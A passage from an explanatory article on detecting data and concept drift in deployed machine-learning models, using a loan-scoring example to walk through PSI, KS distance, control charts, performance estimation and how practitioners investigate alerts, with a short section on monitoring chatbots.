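| Under 30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 30 to 39 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 40 to 54 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 55 and over | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The live bars are taller on the left and shorter on the right, so live applicants are younger. Some software makes this comparison easier by choosing bins that each hold a tenth of the reference data. The reference bars are then level, and any slope in the live bars is a change. *Harbormaster* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unusual events at sea, uses such bins and leaves the two outermost open to include values beyond the reference range. Equal bins aren't always possible when many values are tied. Minitab keeps tied values together, according to its documentation page *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, so the bins for an input with many round numbers, such as loan amount,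 can hold very different shares of the data.

Cumulative distribution curves avoid bins. For each age, the curve's height is the share of applicants who are that age or younger. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

D = largest value of |F_live(x) − F_reference(x)| over all x

The largest gap at the edges of the age bands is 0.10, just below age 40, because half of the training applicants were under 40, compared with 60% of the live ones. A live curve above the reference curve means values have fallen. Where both curves are steep, the vertical gap is hard to judge by eye, so it helps to plot the difference as well. The KS distance is insensitive to rare faults. If a broken form records 2% of incomes as zero, the resulting gap is at most 0.02. The KS distance also requires values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit an input such as application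 channel (online, phone or branch).

An analyst needs a new histogram or cumulative curve for each period, whereas a plot of quantiles over time shows many periods at once. It might have one line each for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of applicants' income, calculated every week. Suppose a website change makes a fifth of applicants enter their monthly income instead of their annual one. The 10th percentile falls sharply, while the median falls only to about the old 37th percentile. On a chart of the median alone, this could look like a mild decline in income. But the outer lines are the noisiest, because in a week with 100 applicants only about ten have incomes below the 10th percentile.

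### Charts of scores, explanations and embeddings

A lender whose model has 50 inputs can start with the model's scores, which combine the inputs in the way the model uses them. Each week, an analyst can plot quantiles of the scores or the share of applicants above the threshold. The average score alone is less reliable. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, drift in two inputs can cancel out if one makes applicants look riskier and the other safer. The average risk then stays level, and only the charts of those inputs show the drift.

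Attribution charts show which inputs are responsible for a change in scores. The analyst calculates Shapley values for live applicants and plots their average size for each input over time. An input that the model ignores can drift a long way without moving its line. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues, 2022) found that changes in attributions can indicate changes in performance on tabular data better than methods that compare distributions. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a study of fraud detection, found that explanations made before the inputs drifted were still informative but less faithful to the model's current decisions than fresh ones, which is a reason to recalculate attributions on live data.

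Images and text have no individual inputs worth plotting, so software converts each case into an embedding, a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers, and projects the embeddings onto two dimensions to make a scatterplot. Similar cases usually appear close together, so live points in an otherwise empty region suggest a new kind of case. Common projection methods such as t-SNE are better at keeping neighbours together than at preserving distances, so the width of a gap between clusters means little. Separate projections of two months of data can also differ even when nothing has changed.

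DriftVis, which Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) presented in *Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics*, combines such a scatterplot with a line chart of the overall amount of drift. The paper uses "concept drift" broadly, and what the tool measures is data drift. Its measure is the energy distance:

d = (2A − B − C) / 2A

A is the average distance between a training case and a live case, B is the average distance within the training data and C is the average distance within the live data. If two training applicants are aged 30 and 50 and two live applicants are aged 40 and 60, A is 15 and B and C are both 10 (counting each applicant's zero distance from themselves), so d = 10 / 30 = 0.33. The distance d is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

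When the drift line in DriftVis rises, the analyst turns to the scatterplot to see where the new cases are. The scatterplot uses a constrained form of t-SNE and animation so that people can follow changes over time. Yang and colleagues designed the tool after two months of weekly discussions with four experts, one of whom was a co-author. The experts found a single drift number insufficient. One expert's model, which predicted whether computer motherboards met quality standards, had once rejected good boards because a new batch had a different height. Another expert had traced a drop in performance to a camera that someone had moved, a problem that might be fixed without changing the model. The evidence for DriftVis is a quantitative experiment and two case studies, one on weather and one on the topics of academic papers.

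### Choosing the reference window

Comparing live data with the training data shows how far applicants have moved from those the model learned from, but the comparison works badly if the two datasets contain different kinds of people. A lender that trained its model only on people it lent to, but now scores everyone who applies, will see a gap from the first day. The first few weeks of live data would be a better reference for detecting later changes.

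Comparing each month with the one before detects sudden faults but can miss slow drift. If the share of applicants under 30 rises by half a percentage point a month, no monthly comparison looks alarming, yet after two years the share has risen by 12 points. Many teams will also want to compare each month with a fixed earlier period.

Seasonal changes can be mistaken for drift when the reference window covers a different part of the cycle. Suppose students raise the share of applicants under 30 to 0.35 every September, and the other age bands shrink in proportion. The population stability index, explained below, is about 0.115 each September when calculated against the training shares, above the customary cut-off of 0.1. It is close to zero when calculated against the previous September. Shorter cycles have the same effect, so a lender that gets more online applications at weekends should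 compare Sundays with Sundays. Such comparisons need at least one full cycle of earlier data, and a single unusual September would be a poor baseline for the next.

A familiar cycle can still harm a model's predictions if the training data omitted part of that cycle. A model trained without September's students may predict badly for them every year, so a matched reference window would remove a warning that the lender needed.

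### The population stability index

Banks often summarise the difference between two histograms with the population stability index, or PSI. With p as a bin's live share and q as its training share,

PSI = sum over bins of (p − q) × ln(p / q).

Every term is zero or positive, because p − q and ln(p / q) have the same sign. For the four age bands:

| Age | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
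| Under 30 | 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.0112 |
| 30 to 39 | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| 40 to 54 | −0.05 | −0.182 | 0.0091 |
| 55 and over | −0.05 | −0.288 | 0.0144 |

The total is 0.042, well below 0.1, so a bank that follows the usual rule would do nothing.

A chi-squared test compares the same shares but also uses the number of live cases, n. With the training shares, q, treated as fixed, the test statistic is n × sum of (p − q)² / q, or n × 0.0417 here. With 100 live applicants, the statistic is about 4.2 and the p-value is about 0.24. With 10,000, the statistic is about 417 and the p-value is practically zero, although the histograms and the PSI are the same in both cases.

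The verdicts differ because the test measures the evidence that any change has happened. A difference of 5 points is five people in each band with 100 applicants, which chance could easily produce, but 500 people with 10,000. The result becomes significant at the 5% level at about 188 applicants. Neither verdict shows whether the change matters to the lender. Du Pisanie and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test rejects stability with p = 0.0015, although few people would call such a population unstable.

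The PSI has the opposite weakness, since its cut-offs ignore the number of cases. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the cut-offs to a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index. In Lewis's example, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs investigation, and anything above 0.25 may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis didn't derive these figures from a defined size of shift or from sampling error. Some teams use 0.2 instead of 0.25, which Solozobov describes as typical in financial services.

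If nothing has changed, n × PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. The average PSI from chance alone is therefore about 3 / n with four bins, which is 0.03 for 100 applicants and 0.0003 for 10,000. Most of the 0.042 could be noise in the smaller sample but not in the larger. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI reaches 0.25 with ten equal bins:

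| Live cases | No real change | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The left column is clear evidence against using the rule on small portfolios. The right column is weaker evidence against it, because with enough data the index settles near its true value of 0.1, and the rule was never meant to justify rebuilding a model at that value.

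Their alternative is to state a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points in any band, and test whether the shift exceeds it. In the age example, every band moved by exactly 5 points, so the test would raise no alarm with either 100 or 10,000 applicants. The lender still has to decide what shift it can tolerate. *Harbormaster* has a simpler rule, which reports drift if the PSI is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and a KS test gives p below 0.05. The age example also raises no alarm under this rule at either sample size.

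Empty bins can distort the PSI because they make its logarithm infinite, so software needs a workaround. *Harbormaster* replaces an empty bin's share with one in a million. A bin with 10% of the reference data and no live cases would then add about 1.15 to the PSI, over four times the highest cut-off. The formula in Potgieter and colleagues' paper omits empty live bins, so the same bin would add nothing.

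Values from real loans show how unevenly inputs can drift. *CredWise* (2026), which describes a system for assessing credit risk, compares loans from 2007–2016 with those from the next two years:

| Input | PSI in 2017 | PSI in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revolving credit in use | 0.097 | 0.331 |
| Interest rate | 0.074 | 0.153 |
| Loan amount | 0.027 | 0.060 |
| Annual income | 0.006 | 0.010 |

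Within a year, the first input went from needing no action to possibly requiring a new model, by Lewis's cut-offs. According to the paper, these values alone do not show that the model got worse or why the inputs changed. Lenders set interest rates themselves, so drift in the interest-rate row might reflect a new pricing policy as much as new borrowers.

### Control charts

A control chart plots a statistic over time, with a line at its expected value and limits on either side. The chart is a formal test as well as a visual check, because an analyst calculates the limits in advance and any point outside them triggers an alarm.

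Suppose the lender scores 400 applicants a week and expects to flag 15%. The standard error of the weekly share is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) = 0.018. Limits set three standard errors either side of the expected 15% are 9.6% and 20.4%. If nothing changes, a point falls outside them about once in 370 weeks. If the true share rises to 17.5%, as when defaults became more frequent in the earlier example, the first point outside the limits comes after about 15 weeks on average. Narrower limits shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

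A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, gives a better trade by adding up small deviations instead of judging each week separately. To detect a rise, the software updates a running total each week:

new total = larger of 0 and (old total + weekly share − 0.15 − 0.0125)

The 0.0125 is an allowance, set at half the rise the lender wants to detect, that keeps ordinary noise from building up in the total. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a limit, here 0.0625. If the weekly share were exactly 0.175, the total would grow by 0.0125 a week and pass the limit in the sixth week. A second total detects falls in the same way.

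| Chart | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after a rise to 17.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Limits at two standard errors | 22 weeks | 3.5 weeks |
| Limits at three standard errors | 370 weeks | 15 weeks |
| CUSUM | About 350 weeks | About 6 weeks |

A CUSUM chart works best for small, lasting changes of about the size the analyst set it up to detect. Ordinary control limits catch a sudden jump just as quickly. Hospitals face the same trade-off, and *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a study of monitoring for clinical AI, cites several uses of CUSUM charts to monitor models over time.

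These calculations assume that weeks are independent and have no seasonal pattern, and they cover only one chart. A lender that watches 20 unrelated inputs with limits at two standard errors should expect almost one false alarm a week, and someone has to investigate each one. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, who reported difficulty setting alert thresholds and fatigue from too many alerts.

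An ordinary hypothesis test at the 5% level, repeated every week, gives a false alarm about every 20 weeks. Solozobov recommends looking at sequential methods, such as confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks the data.

Once outcomes arrive, analysts can chart the model's errors. This shows whether a shift in the data matters, but it delays detection. *DriftGuard* (2026) reports that, in simulations of drift in supply-chain forecasting, a detector based on errors caught 92% of changes but took 12 days to distinguish them from normal variation. A combination of several detectors caught 97.8% in an average of 4.2 days. A lender charting its own errors would wait longer than this, because loan outcomes take longer to arrive than sales figures.

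### Two blind spots

Charts of single inputs cannot show a change in how inputs combine. Suppose half of applicants have low incomes and half have high debts, both in training and now, but the combinations have changed:

| Applicants | Training | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, low debt | 40% | 10% |
| Low income, high debt | 10% | 40% |
| High income, low debt | 10% | 40% |
| High income, high debt | 40% | 10% |

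The correlation between income and debt has gone from +0.6 to −0.6, and four times as many people have the riskiest combination. Yet both histograms are unchanged and both PSIs are zero. A chart of scores would probably reveal the change, because a sensible model gives high scores to people with low incomes and high debts. A heat map of correlations would also reveal it. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) reduces the difference between two correlation matrices to one number by subtracting one from the other, squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root, which here gives √(1.2² + 1.2²) = 1.7. Correlations also miss some changes, such as a new combination of three inputs that leaves the relationship between every pair unchanged.

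No chart of inputs or scores can reveal concept drift when the inputs stay the same. Suppose a recession hits 500 applicants who would previously have repaid and whom the model doesn't flag. The 10,000 applicants look exactly as they did before:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged applicants | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Defaulters flagged | 600 | 600 |
| Defaulters missed | 400 | 900 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.40 |

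When concept drift leaves the inputs to a fixed model unchanged, the model's scores, attributions and embeddings stay the same too. Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 card transactions by introducing artificial drift and withholding the outcomes for 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators detected every case of drift that involved the inputs, but none of the concept drift that left them unchanged. Any detector that uses only inputs would necessarily miss the latter. This matters particularly in fraud, where criminals change their methods while trying to keep their transactions looking normal.

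### How much data it takes to detect a shift

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) measured how well statistical tests detect shifts in images, which have too many inputs to chart one by one. They altered handwritten digits and small photographs, for example by adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one category. They compared the altered images with the originals, using either the raw pixels or simpler summaries.

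The best summary overall was the output of a classifier trained for the original task. They ran a KS test on each of its ten category scores and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests to limit false alarms. Across all the shifts, the detection rates were:

| New images | Raw pixels | Classifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 70% |
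| 10,000 | 72% | 79% |

When run on the scores, the tests detected 54% of large shifts with 20 images, but needed 10,000 images to detect the same percentage of small shifts. This supports charting a model's scores first. The advantage may be smaller for the loan model, which produces one score per case instead of ten.

Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. In one experiment, the new images showed objects from the opposite side to the original images. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits also differed, with p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for images of the digit 6. The training sixes leaned slightly further to the right, but the difference hardly looks significant and did not harm the classifier.

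To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old. They then checked the original model's accuracy on the images that the second classifier most confidently identified as new. This check requires correct labels, which a person can supply in seconds for a photograph but which aren't available for a new loan until the borrower has had time to default.

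### Whether input drift predicts a loss of accuracy

The age example shows why drift may do little harm. Suppose the loan model misclassifies 19% of applicants under 30, 13% of those aged 30 to 39, 11% of those aged 40 to 54 and 10% of those 55 and over. The overall error rate is 13% with the training data's mix of ages and 13.6% with the live mix, if each group's error rate stays the same. A test on 10,000 applicants would find very strong evidence of drift, yet accuracy would fall by only about half a percentage point. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* illustrates a case with no loss of accuracy, in which the data move within each category but never cross the classifier's boundary.

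Recent evidence suggests that the size of a shift can even rank harm in the wrong order. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, tested two general-purpose forecasting models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on nine shifts in road traffic. They measured each shift mainly with the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between two cumulative distribution curves. For traffic volumes in one of the three datasets, the results were:

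| Shift | Wasserstein distance | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays to weekends | 55 | +29% | +8% |
| Sensors in one area to those elsewhere | 93 | −26% | −26% |
| Peak to off-peak hours | 142 | −34% | −35% |

The smallest shift was the only harmful one, and the models made smaller errors in off-peak hours, when the shift was largest. Across all nine shifts, the correlation between distance and change in error was −0.47 (p = 0.20). This does not support the usual assumption that larger shifts do more harm, but it does not establish that they do less. The KS distance and the difference in means predicted the change in error no better.

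One reason is that both models rescale each stretch of recent data by its own mean and standard deviation before forecasting. If traffic halves, the distance is large but the rescaled data look much the same. Loan models normally don't rescale data this way, so the result may not apply to them. Bishi and colleagues studied only traffic and only two models, and their sensor result reversed when they grouped the sensors differently. They also cite a study that compared separate datasets and found a correlation above 0.60 between the Wasserstein distance and forecasting models' errors.

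Input drift can harm a model's performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, the performance of every fraud model declined steadily over four successive periods, although the researchers found no significant change in the relation between inputs and fraud. Their test could have missed such a change, known as concept drift, so changing inputs may not fully explain the decline. Together, these studies justify treating a drift chart as a reason to check performance, not as a measure of how much performance has fallen.

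There is little evidence on how well monitoring works on live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it on a live system, and 45 reported no formal evaluation.

### Estimating performance before outcomes arrive

An analyst can estimate performance from the model's scores instead of measuring drift. If the scores are calibrated, their sum over any group is that group's expected number of defaults. Suppose the 1,500 flagged applicants have an average score of 0.40 and the other 8,500 have an average of 0.047. The model should then catch about 600 defaulters and miss about 400, a recall of 0.60. The lender can plot this estimate every week without waiting for any defaults.

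*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest confidence-based estimator, which estimates accuracy from the model's average confidence. In simulated data drift, this estimator beat more complex methods in many cases, but the best method depended heavily on the case. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, whose monitoring software uses this kind of estimate.

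The analyst can also reweight old applicants with known outcomes, giving more weight to those who resemble the current ones. The age-band calculation above is a simple example, with a weight of 0.25 / 0.20 = 1.25 for applicants under 30. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that such methods commonly assume that the relation between inputs and outcomes hasn't changed.

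Errors in the estimates can be large. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares many methods of estimating recall and precision. In one test, on artificially altered photographs, estimates from the model's unadjusted confidence were wrong by about 40 percentage points on average, and the best method was wrong by 8.5. A lender could not rely on either to detect a fall in recall from 0.60 to 0.55.

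Estimates can also trigger alarms. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) describes a detector that raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that errors have increased, without using any new outcomes. In tests on predicting who earned more than $50,000, using American census data from different states and years, it detected 48% of harmful shifts and gave few false alarms. Because it missed the rest, the absence of an alarm from such a detector is weak evidence that a model is still accurate.

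All of these estimates can fail under concept drift. In the recession example, the scores don't change, so the estimated recall stays at 0.60 while the true recall is 0.40. Solozobov notes that confidence-based estimates are usually too optimistic in such cases, when an accurate warning matters most. The lender can shorten the wait by also charting early signs of trouble, such as missed first payments, and comparing them with the number among earlier groups of borrowers at the same point in their loans.

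## What teams do when a monitoring chart moves

When a drift chart moves, someone has to find out why and decide whether to act. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups to ask practitioners how they do this. The 37 participants came from six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. One retailer's team expects about 5% of its model's predictions to be positive. If the share jumps to 20%, the team concludes that something is wrong with either the population or the model, but the jump alone doesn't show which.

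The lender could face the same jump. Suppose it automatically refuses applicants who score 0.5 or more and reviews the others it flags more closely. In a normal week, 20 of its 400 applicants (5%) score 0.5 or more, but this week 80 do (20%).

### Deciding whether to investigate

The standard error of the lender's weekly share is about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise of 15 points is far too large to be due to chance. Most changes are less clear. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that it is easy to see a metric rise or fall but hard to interpret the change, because metrics "naturally go up or down".

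Teams that track many metrics get many false alarms. One team in the focus groups reduces them by acting only when several signals move together, such as the share of missing values in an input and the distribution of the model's predictions. Suppose the lender watches 20 unrelated inputs and the share of high scores, all with limits at two standard errors. The inputs alone give almost one false alarm a week. If the lender acts only when the share of high scores and at least one input are outside their limits in the same week, it gets a false alarm about once in 36 weeks. The true rate will be somewhat higher, because the scores depend on the inputs and this calculation treats them as independent.

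The combined rule also misses some real problems. If the relationship between income and debt changes but the chart of each input stays level, only the scores move, so the lender gets no alarm. The practitioner who described the rule said it gives "a much cleaner signal", which is encouraging but doesn't show how many faults the rule misses.

### Checking the data upstream

Faulty data is the first thing to rule out because it is common. Practitioners in six of the seven sessions described problems with data integrity, which Leest and colleagues identify as the dominant type of failure. Practitioners in six sessions also tracked prediction metrics, such as the share of positive predictions, as a general warning of trouble anywhere upstream.

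The analyst works backwards from the scores to the model's inputs, then to the tables that supplied them and finally to the original sources. At each stage, the analyst compares the row count, the share of missing values, the minimum and maximum, and the time of the last update with those of a normal week. The lender's analyst finds that 63 of this week's 400 applicants have a recorded income of zero, compared with none in a normal week.

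This search can be slow when data passes through many steps. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imported its source data. Teams in only two of the seven sessions described having a graph of how data flows from source to model. One of them used its graph to quickly find which filter had reduced the number of cases. The other took a few months to notice that one of its filters was excluding a quarter of its data.

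### Breaking the chart down by segment

The next step is to draw a separate line for each segment of applicants. Practitioners in four of the seven sessions tracked segments, such as countries or types of customer. The lender's analyst starts with how people applied:

| Channel | Applicants | Scores of 0.5 or more, normal week | Scores of 0.5 or more, this week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | 240 | 12 | 72 |
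| Phone | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Branch | 60 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 400 | 20 | 80 |

The whole rise comes from online applicants. That narrows the search for a cause, although an online advertising campaign could produce the same table. A shift across every segment can also be a clue. When one team saw this, with more false positives in some segments and more false negatives in others, it suspected an internal fault. The cause was an outage in a system that supplied its data.

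The analyst should plot each segment's size as well as its rate. Suppose 43% of applicants from a price-comparison website normally score 0.5 or more, compared with 3% of everyone else. If the website's share of applicants grows from 5% to 42.5%, the overall rate rises from 5% to 20% even though neither segment's rate has changed. The lender should then ask why the website's share has grown, since the model would be scoring each segment as before.

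A fault can also create a gap between groups. Suppose 84% of applicants under 30 apply online, compared with 52% of older applicants. If the fault affects online applicants of all ages equally, the lender automatically refuses 26% of the younger group and 18% of the older one, up from the usual 5% for both. A fairness check before deployment could not have revealed this gap, because the model itself has not changed.

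### Comparing dates with releases and events

A weekly chart is too coarse to match a change to its cause, so the analyst plots the share of high scores by day and adds vertical lines for software releases, settings changes and known outside events. The jump began on a Wednesday, and the lender had released a new online application form the night before.

Many teams have this information but don't put it on the chart. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that the team records every version of its configuration, but "no one goes ahead and automatically correlates it" with changes in the metrics.

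A matching date is only weak evidence if a team releases something every day, because every jump will then follow a release. The analyst can test whether the new form caused the jump by submitting the same made-up application through the old form and the new one. Here, the new form sends income under a different field name, so the lender's software finds nothing under the old name and fills in zero.

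Outside events are harder to match to a change in the chart because few teams record them. Teams mostly rely on colleagues who know the business. In one session, a practitioner described analysts as "constantly eyeballing the time-series" of the system's final decisions. In another, someone said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." These colleagues may recognise the effect of a sales campaign at once, but if nobody writes down the explanation, the team has to ask again when the next campaign moves the chart.

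### Obtaining outcomes that the model hides

The lender can fix its form without waiting for outcomes. If instead the incomes were correct and the form had not changed, the extra applicants with high scores might really be riskier, or the model might be wrong about them. The lender would need outcomes to tell which, but it refuses these applicants, so it never learns whether they would have repaid.

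Control traffic lets a lender test the model on applicants it would normally reject. The lender scores everyone but ignores the score for a small random share of applicants and lends to them anyway. If 80 people a week score 0.5 or more for ten weeks, and the lender approves a random 5% of them, it makes 40 loans. If the scores are calibrated, it should expect at least 20 defaults. If only 5 people default, the rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 26%, so the model is greatly overestimating these people's risk. The selection has to be random because staff would probably choose the safest applicants.

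Practitioners in two of the seven sessions described using control groups like this. In two others, regulation or the risk of losses prevented their use. The lender would lose money on at least 20 of the 40 loans if the scores were right, and it might wait a year to find out whether they were.

### Ignoring, repairing, rolling back or retraining

The right response depends on the cause:

| What the team finds | Reasonable response |
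|---|---|
| A broken input | Repair it and rescore the people it affected |
| A faulty new version or setting | Roll back to the previous one |
| Riskier applicants whom the model scores correctly | Leave the model alone |
| A lasting change that makes the scores wrong | Retrain on recent outcomes |
| A passing event | Wait, and mark the period in the training data |

The lender rolls back the form, recovers the missing incomes and rescores the 63 applicants. It also has to contact those it wrongly refused.

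Retraining is a poor automatic response. One practitioner described a model that was retrained on data from a temporary event, adapted to it, and performed worse once the event ended. In the lender's case, retraining would leave the form broken and could teach the new model to treat a recorded income of zero as meaningful.

In their 2026 review of 94 sources on monitoring, Naveed and colleagues found two main automated responses, retraining and guardrails that block or alter unacceptable output. Both are usually preset actions taken without first establishing the cause. The review also found that detection and alerts are mostly automatic, while investigation is still largely manual. Locating the cause among connected components was the most frequently reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources, but few offered direct help with it.

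### A dashboard for incomplete data

A chart of live performance can also move because some of the data behind it is missing. In *AI Total*, Sopan and Berlin (2021) describe an early dashboard designed for this problem. They built it at the security company Sophos to monitor models that detect malicious files and to compare those models with other companies' detection products.

These models and products don't all score the same files, and the detection rate of one that scores only the easiest tenth can look excellent. The dashboard therefore draws a red border around the performance bars of any model or product that scored too small a share of the files. A separate chart shows the share each one scored.

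A slider controls which files count towards the comparison. At 50%, the charts include only files that at least half the models and products scored. At 100%, they include only files that all of them scored, which makes the comparison fairer but may leave too few files for a reliable result. Even with the slider, the labels can't be trusted if most verdicts are missing, because the correct label for each file depends partly on other companies' verdicts.

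In the first of two investigations that Sopan and Berlin describe, performance suddenly dropped for a model that checks Microsoft Office files, and a red border showed that the model had not scored all of them. The data-quality charts showed a surge of incoming files, and a breakdown by type showed that most were Excel files, many of them malformed. Performance recovered when the team excluded Excel files. This identified the source of the drop, but the model was still missing malicious Excel files.

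In one case, a model for detecting malicious PDF files did poorly on one family of malware. An analyst opened some samples and found that the system was giving the model compressed archives without unpacking the PDFs inside. The team fixed the software that prepared the files. An overall detection rate could easily have hidden this fault, because it affected only part of the data.

The paper offers these cases and the team's experience as evidence, without a formal evaluation. This lack of formal evaluation is still common. In the 2026 review, only nine of the approaches and tools had been evaluated live, eight of them in academic publications, and another 24 had only offline or controlled tests. Teams choosing a monitoring product therefore have little independent evidence that it will find faults sooner.

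### How many practitioners monitor, and how long repairs take

In their 2025 survey of 91 practitioners in 11 countries, Naveed and colleagues found that 77% monitored machine-learning systems in use. Of all respondents, 47% did so mainly by automated means, 19% manually, 9% through user feedback and 2% with a mixture. More experienced practitioners were no more likely to use automation.

The 77% is the share of people who monitor models, not the share of models that are monitored. The paper cites a 2024 survey of 188 practitioners that found most models in use were not monitored. Both results could be accurate, since someone who monitors only one of four systems still counts as monitoring. About half of those who did not monitor said they had never had a problem with a system in use, but they might not have noticed one.

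Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and less than a day for 16%. About 40% needed three days or more, including 12% who needed over a week. After three days, the lender's form would already have caused dozens of mistaken refusals.

Only 34% of the respondents, about 31 people, answered the question about difficulties. They most often complained about the extra work of monitoring, including alert fatigue, and the difficulty of choosing metrics and setting thresholds. Methods for setting thresholds exist, and 19 sources in the 2026 review address some part of the problem, but a lender must still decide how many missed faults to accept to avoid a false alarm.

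Few respondents monitored fairness, although many considered it important. Fairness and bias made up 8% of the priorities respondents selected, compared with 12% for model performance. Naveed and colleagues suggest that the extra work of setting up separate monitors may be one reason. Another is missing data, since one respondent lacked enough correct labels to compare subgroups. The lender could have seen the gap between younger and older applicants without outcome data, but only by plotting refusals by age.

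These figures are a rough guide to practice. About 78% of respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and two thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer. The researchers recruited 63 respondents mostly through LinkedIn messages and paid the other 28 through an online research platform. They could not confirm anyone's employer, and the repair times are respondents' own estimates. The focus group accounts are also unverified, because the researchers did not examine the teams' dashboards or incident records. Counts such as "four of seven" show which practices came up in conversation, but can't be used to estimate how common those practices are across the industry.

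### Monitoring generative systems

A generative system produces text, images or other content, so it often has no single score or predicted positive rate to plot. If the lender ran a chatbot to answer questions about loans, the lender could still chart response times, errors and costs, but all three could stay level while the answers got worse.

Many monitoring products therefore use a second language model to rate each answer for qualities such as relevance or agreement with the source documents, and then plot the average rating. If the chatbot's average falls, its answers may have become worse, customers may be asking harder questions, or someone may have updated the rating model. The lender can investigate much as it did with the loan model, by splitting the ratings by topic and comparing the date of the fall with recent releases.

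The analyst can also read traces, which record the steps behind an answer, including the documents the system retrieved and any tools it used. A trace may show that the chatbot retrieved last year's interest rates, which the final answer alone would not reveal. But a small sample can easily miss rare faults. If 1% of conversations contain an error, a random sample of 50 has only about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, compared with about 95% for a sample of 300.

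The evidence for these methods comes mostly from the companies that sell them. Of the 50 sources on generative AI in the 2026 review, 46 came from outside conventional academic publishing, and 33 were tool websites. Some vendors report thousands of customers or faster repairs, but Naveed and colleagues point out that wide adoption doesn't show that a tool detects problems accurately. They also point out that there is little evidence on how well evaluators agree with users and experts.

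People who build products on language models still rely heavily on their own reading of the output. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they evaluate these products before and after release. Seventeen collected user feedback, and 12 did what they called "vibe checks", trying the system informally and judging whether the output seemed right. Only three used a language model as an evaluator. One designer ran similar prompts for different fictional characters, scored each result out of ten in a spreadsheet and compared the totals. The designer still based the scores on a personal sense of whether a line sounded like the character.

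Several interviewees doubted the value of simple thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If approval of the lender's chatbot falls from 90% to 80%, the chart doesn't show whether the answers were wrong, rude or too long. Some teams added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. Even then, a team may know that answers are wrong without knowing whether to change the instructions, the document search or the model. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap.

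An overall chart can be especially hard to interpret when several changes overlap. Anthropic described such a case in its account of complaints about its coding assistant, Claude Code, in spring 2026. Several changes had affected different parts of its traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company began investigating reports in early March, but at first it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. One cause was an instruction to give shorter answers, which Anthropic added on 16 April and removed four days later. Combined with other changes to the instructions, it reduced coding quality.

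Privacy rules can prevent teams from reading conversations to investigate such complaints. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of an earlier episode, when three bugs made answers worse. The company's evaluations missed the decline, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users had not submitted as feedback.

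## When plots and statistical tests disagree

A drift chart can look alarming when nothing has changed. A residual plot can look clean when a formal test rejects the model, either because the plot hides a real problem or because the test detects a defect too small to matter.

### Settings that hide a fault

Plotting software sets most of a chart's options by default, and a poor setting can hide a large flaw in the data. In a 2018 experiment by Correll and colleagues, people looked for the one flawed dataset among 20 small charts. When a fifth of the flawed dataset's values were identical, participants picked it out 35% of the time from heavily smoothed density plots, but 85% of the time from plots of faint dots.

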